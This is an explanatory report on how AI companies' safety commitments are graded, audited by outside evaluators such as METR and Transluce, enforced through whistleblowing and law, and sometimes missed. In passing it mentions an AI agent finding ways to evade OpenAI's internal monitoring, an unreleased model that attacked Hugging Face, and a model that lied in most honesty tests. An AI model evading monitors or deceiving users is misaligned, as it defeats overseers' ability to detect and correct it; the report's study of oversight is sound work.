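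The letter grades exaggerate some differences between companies and hide others. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the underlying scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. On the index's scale, a C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 and Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. OpenAI got the same letter as Google DeepMind despite scoring 0.27 higher.

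The index is more useful than the older studies for tracking recent changes. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Wang and colleagues could not have recorded this because the White House commitments contain no promise to pause.

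The index is less helpful on weight security, because none of its six areas is specifically about it and the overall grade covers many other things. For instance, the panel criticised Anthropic's military work, which has nothing to do with whether someone could steal its models. eWeek also warned that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

A tracker launched in December 2026 tests the models themselves instead of scoring what companies publish. The models differed widely in how they behaved as agents, and open-weight models did worst, as Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

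A single grade for a company can hide large differences in how its models behave, even when they all fall under one framework. Tests like these don't rely on what companies say about themselves, because outsiders can run a model and watch what it does. To test weight security, outsiders would have to try to break into the company.

### Does a low score mean weak security or silence?

Wang and colleagues accept that companies have good reason to keep the details of their security from attackers, and that companies never promised to publish those details. Only the commitment on public reporting requires publication. A company could therefore keep its security promise in full and still score zero on security.

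The three indicators cannot distinguish a company that lacks a practice from one that has it but doesn't disclose it. For example, if all 16 companies ran good programmes against insider threats but only one said so, the average for that indicator would be 6%, the same as if only one company had such a programme and said so.

Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more without endangering their security. This is convincing for the facts the study asked about. Secrecy is a much better reason to withhold network diagrams than to publish nothing. A company reveals very little by confirming that it has a programme against insider threats, and it need not explain what the programme looks for. Amazon's three pages suggest that companies can safely publish much more than that.

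A promise nobody can check gives the public no assurance, and that applies to high scores as well as low ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got 67% because they described their protections, which the authors did not test. A false or exaggerated description would have earned the same points. Publishing more would raise a company's score even if its security stayed the same.

A zero on weight security is very weak evidence that a company broke its promise, because one would expect many companies that kept it to say nothing. The zero still matters to a customer or government deciding whether to rely on the promise, because the company has given them nothing to rely on. The 17% average is best read as the share of these protections that companies have publicly described, not the share of their promises that they have kept.

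Stelling and colleagues point out that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, so its lawyers may want vaguer wording while the scorers reward precision. Public ratings are useful if they make vagueness embarrassing, but they could also encourage companies to write impressive commitments that they do not intend to keep.

A short public verdict from someone with confidential access would settle much of the dispute without helping attackers.

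### What published documents cannot settle

Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework contains a commitment, but say they cannot tell how good the resulting process is. A company could get a high mark for a clearly stated capability threshold that is set too high to catch a dangerous model in time, or for promising outside audits even if it then chooses a weak auditor.

Their scores also do not show whether a company follows its framework. xAI said in its framework that it would share test results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. The framework's score stayed the same because its text had not changed.

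The study of the White House commitments also cannot show that the commitments caused anything. Companies had commercial reasons to protect their weights before they promised the White House they would, and Wang and colleagues had no record of what each company was doing before it signed. The early signers scored 69%, against 42.5% for the group that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect the early signers scored higher because the commitments fit their businesses better.

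Small differences between companies' scores mean little. In the indicator table, one point separates OpenAI from Anthropic, and the two original scorers disagreed about roughly one indicator in four. On weight security, one point changes a company's score by 33 percentage points. Rankings also depend heavily on what the scorers choose to read. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

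Someone judging a particular promise should therefore use the indicator for that promise rather than the total, read the quotation supporting its score, and check whether the company has published anything since. For weight security, this means reading three entries per company in one study and a few more in the other, which takes less than an hour.

Companies could make the next round of scoring much easier by reporting what they have done about each part of a commitment. Wang and colleagues suggest that signers publish such a report six months after making the commitment. They praise a page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but they do not accept every company's account of its own compliance. Salesforce, for instance, claimed credit for a scheme that rewards people who find security flaws, without saying whether the scheme covered its AI systems. On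 the suggested schedule, the first reports from the six companies that signed the Accord would be due at the end of March 2027.

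## Checks from inside: auditors, embedded evaluators and staff reports

Someone who scores companies using only published documents cannot tell whether a company has weak security or just hasn't described its security, but someone with confidential access can. How far the public can rely on that person depends on who chose and paid them, what they could see and who could stop them from publishing. It also depends on whether they checked the company's procedure or its results, since a company can follow every step of its policy and still fail to recognize that a model is dangerous.

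### When a company checks itself

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and admitted four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the wording required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.
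- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the required sixfold buffer, and it relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The first two were procedural lapses, but the other two matter more because they affect results. A weak test can make a model look safer than it is, and a company that cannot measure the buffer does not know how soon the next model might be dangerous.

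The review disclosed a three-day delay that nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered. But Anthropic also decided what counted as a shortfall, and it published its list of shortfalls alongside the new policy, which relaxed two of the rules it had failed to meet, on the testing interval and the buffer.

A company's admission is good evidence that a lapse happened, but a short list of admitted lapses does little to show that nothing else went wrong. None of the four shortfalls concerned the security of model weights, and readers could not tell whether the reviewers had checked it and found no problems or had not checked it at all.

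The current policy commits the company to regular internal reviews but does not require it to publish them. It adds a useful internal check by giving at least 200 employees each Risk Report without redactions. If an executive misled the public about a report, those employees could notice, but they work for the company and would be taking a risk by objecting.

### An outsider who checks procedure

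About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It has no rules on who the reviewer may be, what they may see or whether the result must be published.

If a model does alarmingly well on a test and Anthropic explains the result away in its Risk Report, the reviewer can confirm that the report came out on time, that the chief executive approved it and that the board received it. Judging the explanation is outside the reviewer's job. In 2024, such a reviewer would have caught the late tests but could easily have missed the weak ones.

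### Outside review of Risk Reports

Anthropic guarantees a separate review of the quality of its reasoning whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, though that review may stay private. It also guarantees one when a report covers a model past the company's automated-research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report is too heavily redacted.

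Anthropic selects the reviewer, but since April 2026 it has needed the Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and everyone above them must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Nor can those people have a relative, partner or housemate at the company. The policy also warns against reviewers whose revenue and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. If Anthropic read that literally, a firm that earned 90% of its income from them would pass. The policy does not specify who pays for the review.

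Between them, the reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic must remove for legal reasons. They may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic also asks them whether the redactions in the public version were justified.

The weakness of the outside review is that Anthropic may act before the reviewers comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board. Anthropic then has a week to send it to the reviewers and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so the public might wait more than five weeks after the approval for an independent opinion. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the Trust begin theirs.

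METR has done several reviews of this kind. In 2025 it examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR saw drafts with and without redactions and asked for further evidence. Both organisations revised their documents as a result.

The following year METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR had seen, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR wrote the updated review because it expected Anthropic to change the report.

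Outside reviewers can therefore get a company to revise its risk assessment, but the public may then see only the corrected text and never learn how bad the first version was. METR addressed this by publishing both versions of its review, with an appendix on the differences between them.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

Even when outsiders review a report, the company decides what goes into it. Outside testers have faced a similar limit, because companies often gave them only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

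On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. It compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks.

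Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories the two defined beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but they have less access and more limited rights to publish.

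The first results came three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

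According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment still raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own. But readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. The reason Anthropic gave for the redactions seems broader than the examples in its October announcement, since almost any detail about fast research could help a competitor. Even a category of redactions that is narrow in general can cover most of what matters in a particular investigation.

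METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise, left less out. It covered the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. An evaluator who works in several companies can also compare them, which no single company can do.

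### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 16 November the company announced its first arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and they are much narrower. OpenAI chose four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** is investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.
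- **METR** is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, is to spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire** analyses what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

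In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He reported that Goodfire had turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the two disagree, Transluce can bypass OpenAI's executives and take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full findings.

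OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. The bigger restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. The model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in an internal model, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

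Apollo's terms are better in one respect, because OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

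Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

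Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. On that evidence, OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's September promise, though it has agreed in principle to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

Limited access can still produce useful findings. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a three-week test by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and learned that the company was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. A procedural review might have confirmed only that OpenAI had a monitoring system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published the same month, reports that the company now monitors all reinforcement learning runs for models at least as capable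 as GPT-6 Astra.

| Check | Who chooses and pays | What the checker sees | Limits on publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 self-review | Anthropic | Internal records | Anthropic decides | Mostly procedure |
| Anthropic's yearly outside review | Anthropic commissions it | No rule | No rule | Procedure |
| Outside review of Risk Reports | Anthropic chooses and the Trust approves; no rule on payment | The report, with only legal redactions | No confidential information | The reasoning and the level of risk |
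| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; redactions in set categories | Risks, incidents and practices |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI chose Apollo | Selected models, data and staff | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm what staff say | Whether models undermine controls |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff; no fee | A handful of models and selected tests | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Quality of OpenAI's tests |

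OpenAI's four assessments concern how models behave and how the company monitors them. None tests whether a thief could copy the weights, so a favourable report would not help anyone judge a promise about weight security.

### What would make the Accord's auditor independent?

The Accord's six signers promised to engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as part of keeping that promise, and he finds this plausible. The Accord does not prohibit it, so a company could meet the deadline with a short pilot whose scope it set, carried out by people it approved.

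Financial auditing has stricter rules. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR would probably have to stand aside under accountants' rules. Anthropic's own rules for reviewers of Risk Reports also exclude partners and housemates, but they don't mention friends or people who share an office.

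Gyges's other main objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. This makes the comparison with bank examiners misleading, because an examiner works for the regulator and the bank cannot dismiss them. METR's only real power is publicity. Outsiders would notice if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, but not if METR softened a report to prevent that.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence because an independent auditor would have to rely on judgement. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR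 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Cotra's argument is strong for the behaviour of models but much weaker for the security of their weights, because security can be tested with a clear result. A hired team can try to get a dummy file out of the building, and a second team can repeat the attempt. An auditor could check a company's security promises more convincingly now than its other promises, yet the Accord does not cover theft.

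For the word "independent" to mean much, the auditor would need at least the following:

- Outside directors, not the executives under review, appoint the auditor and are the only people who can dismiss it.
- The auditor's staff have no shares in the company and no close personal ties to its employees, and the auditor could afford to lose the company's business.
- The auditor can question any employee without the company's permission.
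- The auditor publishes its overall verdict. The company can remove sensitive evidence but not the verdict, and the auditor can say how much the removals matter.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic nearly meets the last two points. Transluce refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure, but nonprofits are unlikely to fund permanent audits of six very rich companies. A shared fund could pay the auditors, so that no company could punish an auditor for criticism by withholding its fee.

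### Staff who report a breach

Employees are often the first to know that a company has missed a commitment, and they may know things that an auditor would not think to ask about. Anthropic's policy lets them report possible breaches anonymously or by name. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded reporting policy, which also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

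Anthropic promises to investigate each report, protect the person who made it and update the board every quarter, whether or not the reports turn out to be justified. If an investigation confirms a serious safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly but only "may" tell the public, so it could keep the finding secret.

The policy also limits non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a company. Anthropic must not use one to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that the clause exists. Employees must still protect confidential information, even after they leave. A former employee could say that security was poor but might face legal trouble for publishing a confidential document that proves it.

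California's SB 53 gives some employees firmer protection. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations of the act. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they do not have to be right. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Because the act requires those developers to follow their published frameworks, it also protects a covered employee who reports a breach of one.

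The act's list of protected recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators. The omission of evaluators matters because the best-known dispute over a safety researcher's dismissal concerns contact with one of them, METR.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In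 a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of letting companies do that. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so this is an advocate's view. The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee can break a rule on confidential information while telling an evaluator something true and important, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who embarrass it. To weigh the two accounts, someone independent would have to read the messages and the rules, and find out how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that did not involve safety.

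Even if OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals make outside checks harder. Five weeks after them, the company invited METR and three other organisations to assess it, under terms that control which employees some of the assessors can speak to freely. Staff who notice an error in an assessor's work now have to weigh correcting it against the risk of being dismissed, as three colleagues were. OpenAI could reduce that fear by stating in writing which information any employee may give an assessor without asking permission.

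## What followed when companies missed their own promises

When someone finds that a company has not kept a voluntary promise, the company usually faces criticism and sometimes changes what it does. In the cases below, from 2024 to 2026, critics relied on the companies' own promises, not on any law.

A company that misses a deadline can still deliver, so the lapse should be judged by how late it was and what the company released in the meantime. If a company breaks the substance of a promise, for instance by releasing a model that its own rules prohibit, publishing something afterwards does not repair the breach. A company that withdraws a promise before it falls due has not broken it, but people who relied on the promise lose its protection, so it matters how much notice the company gave and how close the promise was to taking effect.

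### Seoul signers without a framework

The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 agreed to publish safety frameworks before the French summit, which began on 10 February 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* quotes Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, as saying the commitments would ensure companies provided "transparency and accountability".

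Six of the 16 had no full framework by that date, according to METR: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published grades for the signers nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not fully kept the promise and gave six of them an F. Meta and xAI were among the ten even though both had published a document, because the grades covered content as well as timing. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, summarised the result as six companies fully compliant, four partially compliant and six falling short. The Midas Project's announcement includes no explanation from any of the companies.

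The bad grades had little effect on the six companies that had missed the deadline. Ten months later, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, and none of the six was among them.

The deadline may have had more effect on companies that were already willing to adopt a framework. Bengio and colleagues reported that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025. But the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 arrived in the same year, so the increase can't be attributed to the summit alone.

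### xAI's late framework and its limit on lying

xAI published a draft in February 2025. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, described it as consisting largely of placeholders. The company set itself a new deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed that too, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. xAI (2025) dated the finished framework 20 August, 102 days late. Gallagher reports no reason for the delay.

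In July, xAI released Grok 4, its new flagship model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The company had not yet finished writing its rules for releasing leading models, so the delay mattered more than it would have if xAI had released nothing in the meantime.

A more serious problem came a week after xAI finished its framework. The framework set an unusually clear limit, saying xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The company then released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objected that losing control is arguably a greater danger with a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

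Gallagher has the better argument. If xAI meant to exempt coding models from the limit, it could have written that exception into the framework a week earlier. xAI does have one defence, which is that the framework introduces the thresholds as ones it "may utilize". The word "may" makes a breach harder to prove, but it also means that xAI promised less than it seemed to.

A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. A score that close could mean either that xAI had taken the limit seriously or that it had trained the model with this test in mind. The company also rewrote the framework at the end of December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and xAI (2025) stated at the start of the new version that it complied with the act. The timing and wording suggest that the law prompted this revision more than the critics did.

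### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish a report on each significant new model. In Seoul it also agreed to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in testing, "if at all".

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with no safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported this on 9 April in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. A week later Google published a model card, a document describing a model and its tests, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it added 17 pages on specific tests. According to TIME, the tests showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google mentioned outside testers without naming them.

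Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google had already run its safety tests and would publish the results when the model was ready for full production. But days earlier the company had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published a letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 British lawmakers among the signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. They asked Google to:

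- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- set a timeline for publishing safety reports on future models
- name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they did so

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The lawmakers were right about the report, though the Seoul text gives no date for one, because if "experimental" releases did not count, a company could give a model to everyone and postpone the report indefinitely. Google's silence about its testers is a clearer breach, because the promise lets a company say that no government took part but does not let it refuse to answer. There is no evidence that Google skipped the tests.

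The letter probably did push Google to say more about the model's testing. Google had not answered an earlier press question about whether it had shared the model with governments. When TIME asked about the letter before publishing it, the company named three outside testers and said that AISI had received the model only after its release. No other case here has such a close link between pressure and response, though the response required little of Google.

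Google may also have given AISI earlier access to its next major model. A question to ministers, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is based on the premise that the institute received Gemini 3 before release. The minister would not say which companies had given access to their models, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Even if Google changed its practice, nobody has shown that the letter was the reason.

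Google's reporting remained uneven. Its framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that extra tests had confirmed the launch was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro since the update. If so, the public waited seven days for the report, compared with 34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

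### Other companies' gaps

Other companies missed promises too. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that the group had chosen Google partly because DeepMind is based in London. Some of the other cases drew much less attention. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described two of them in 2024, a year after companies made those promises.

| Date | Promise | What happened | Company's explanation | What followed |
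|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Test models for the ability to copy themselves | Microsoft and Meta did not appear to do so, according to Transformer | Meta said it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor | Criticism in the press |
| 2024 | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models; those of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded ways around their safeguards | None reported | Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on this promise |
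| February 2025 | Publish a report on each significant model | OpenAI released its Deep Research tool and published the report 22 days later, according to TIME | It had tested the tool rigorously before release | Later launches, such as GPT-5, had a report on the same day |
| 2025 | The same | OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, according to Nolan | GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" | Criticism in the press |

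A company can keep the wording of a promise but miss most of its purpose, as the reward schemes show. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that even a scheme with many exclusions arguably complied. OpenAI received full marks a few months later, perhaps because it had widened its scheme or because the scorers accepted a narrow one.

### Disputes over access before release

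In November 2023 Sunak announced that governments and leading AI companies would work together to test new models before release. No published text specified which models the companies would share or when. In a 2024 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, relayed a report in Politico that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI access before release and that only Google DeepMind had. Without a published text, nobody could show whether the three had broken a promise.

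Anthropic let AISI test an earlier version of Mythos in April 2026, but launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did get access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The FT called this the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Google's admission about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

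Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials feared a wider "protectionist" turn among American companies, but the government did not criticise Anthropic openly. A Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said the institute still worked closely with the company and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

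On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to keep the new models from Britain's AISI until the United States had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). One official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle.

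By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, and companies could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported the reversal and described it as a softer stance on international safety work. Permission to share does not show that companies resumed sharing, and the report does not establish that British pressure caused the reversal.

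The Seoul commitments do not require companies to give any government access to their models, so withholding one from AISI did not break them. Critics objected instead to the loss of a useful practice. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such decisions and thought no serious British strategy could rely on AISI for more than another two years.

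A company also has reason to take an informal request from Washington seriously, because in June the government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. AISI has no comparable power. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that in July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, proposed a British regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release.

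### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's change of February 2026 was different, because the company openly dropped its pledge to pause before anyone had shown that the pledge required a pause. But it gave short notice, two weeks after it had struggled to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold.

Holden Karnofsky acknowledged that the old policy had put "an enormous amount of pressure" on such findings, but did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Chief scientist Jared Kaplan pointed to competitors that were "blazing ahead". Gallagher, who quoted both, recalled that critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

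Anthropic lost some trust. Williams and Freund reported complaints that it had made the pledge sound more binding than it was, and agreed that it had failed to correct that impression. This is the fairest criticism, since a footnoted exception does not excuse letting people believe for years that the pledge was stronger. But the company kept its lead in the Future of Life Institute's July ratings, ranking first in five of six areas.

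The strongest public rebuke came on 18 November, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the dropped pledge. The Next Web covered the statement in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they may not agree on what Anthropic should have done instead.

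Anthropic had already answered the charge of racing by arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead. Twelve days after the statement, the company announced a delay in training its next model. The statement may have contributed, but OpenAI's slowdown in August and investor scrutiny as Anthropic went public may have too, and the dates alone are not enough to separate their effects. Anthropic did not restore the pledge, so its critics still had no binding promise.

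### Which pressures had an effect

Journalists and the lawmakers who signed the letter had the most success when they asked for information that the company already had. Google, for example, could name its testers in a single email. Restoring a pledge to pause could put a company behind its competitors, and criticism has not yet persuaded any company to restore one.

Legislators have more influence when companies expect a law to follow. In Britain that expectation weakened. While campaigning in 2024, Peter Kyle said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025, when Kyle was the responsible minister, the government had reportedly delayed its plans in order to align more closely with the Trump administration. When lawmakers wrote to Google that August, they had no bill to cite.

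Customers do not seem to have punished Anthropic for dropping its pledge. Its revenue was reportedly approaching an annual rate of $20 billion that spring, according to Gallagher. Most customers buy a model for what it can do, and few would notice a change to a policy on models that do not exist yet.

Departing employees can draw attention to a problem, but they rarely tie it to a particular promise. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. Public concern about AI rose sharply afterwards. But such a broad complaint does not identify a specific commitment for a company to fix, and a resignation also removes someone who could have objected from inside.

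Competition mostly pushes companies away from keeping their promises. Kaplan cited rivals as a reason to give up a promise, and the firms that pay for training expect a return. The companies that published nothing after Seoul did not copy the ten rivals that had published, though a competitor's good conduct could in principle shame others into matching it.

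## Laws that make a published framework binding

A legislature can make companies follow their safety frameworks without deciding what a good framework contains. It can require each large developer to write a framework, publish it and follow it, and let a public official sue any developer that doesn't. Journalists and campaigners can embarrass a company that ignores its framework, but they can't force it to comply. Because each company still writes its own rules, the same conduct can be lawful at one company and unlawful at another. For example, a company that skips an outside test of its security breaks the law only if its framework promised the test.

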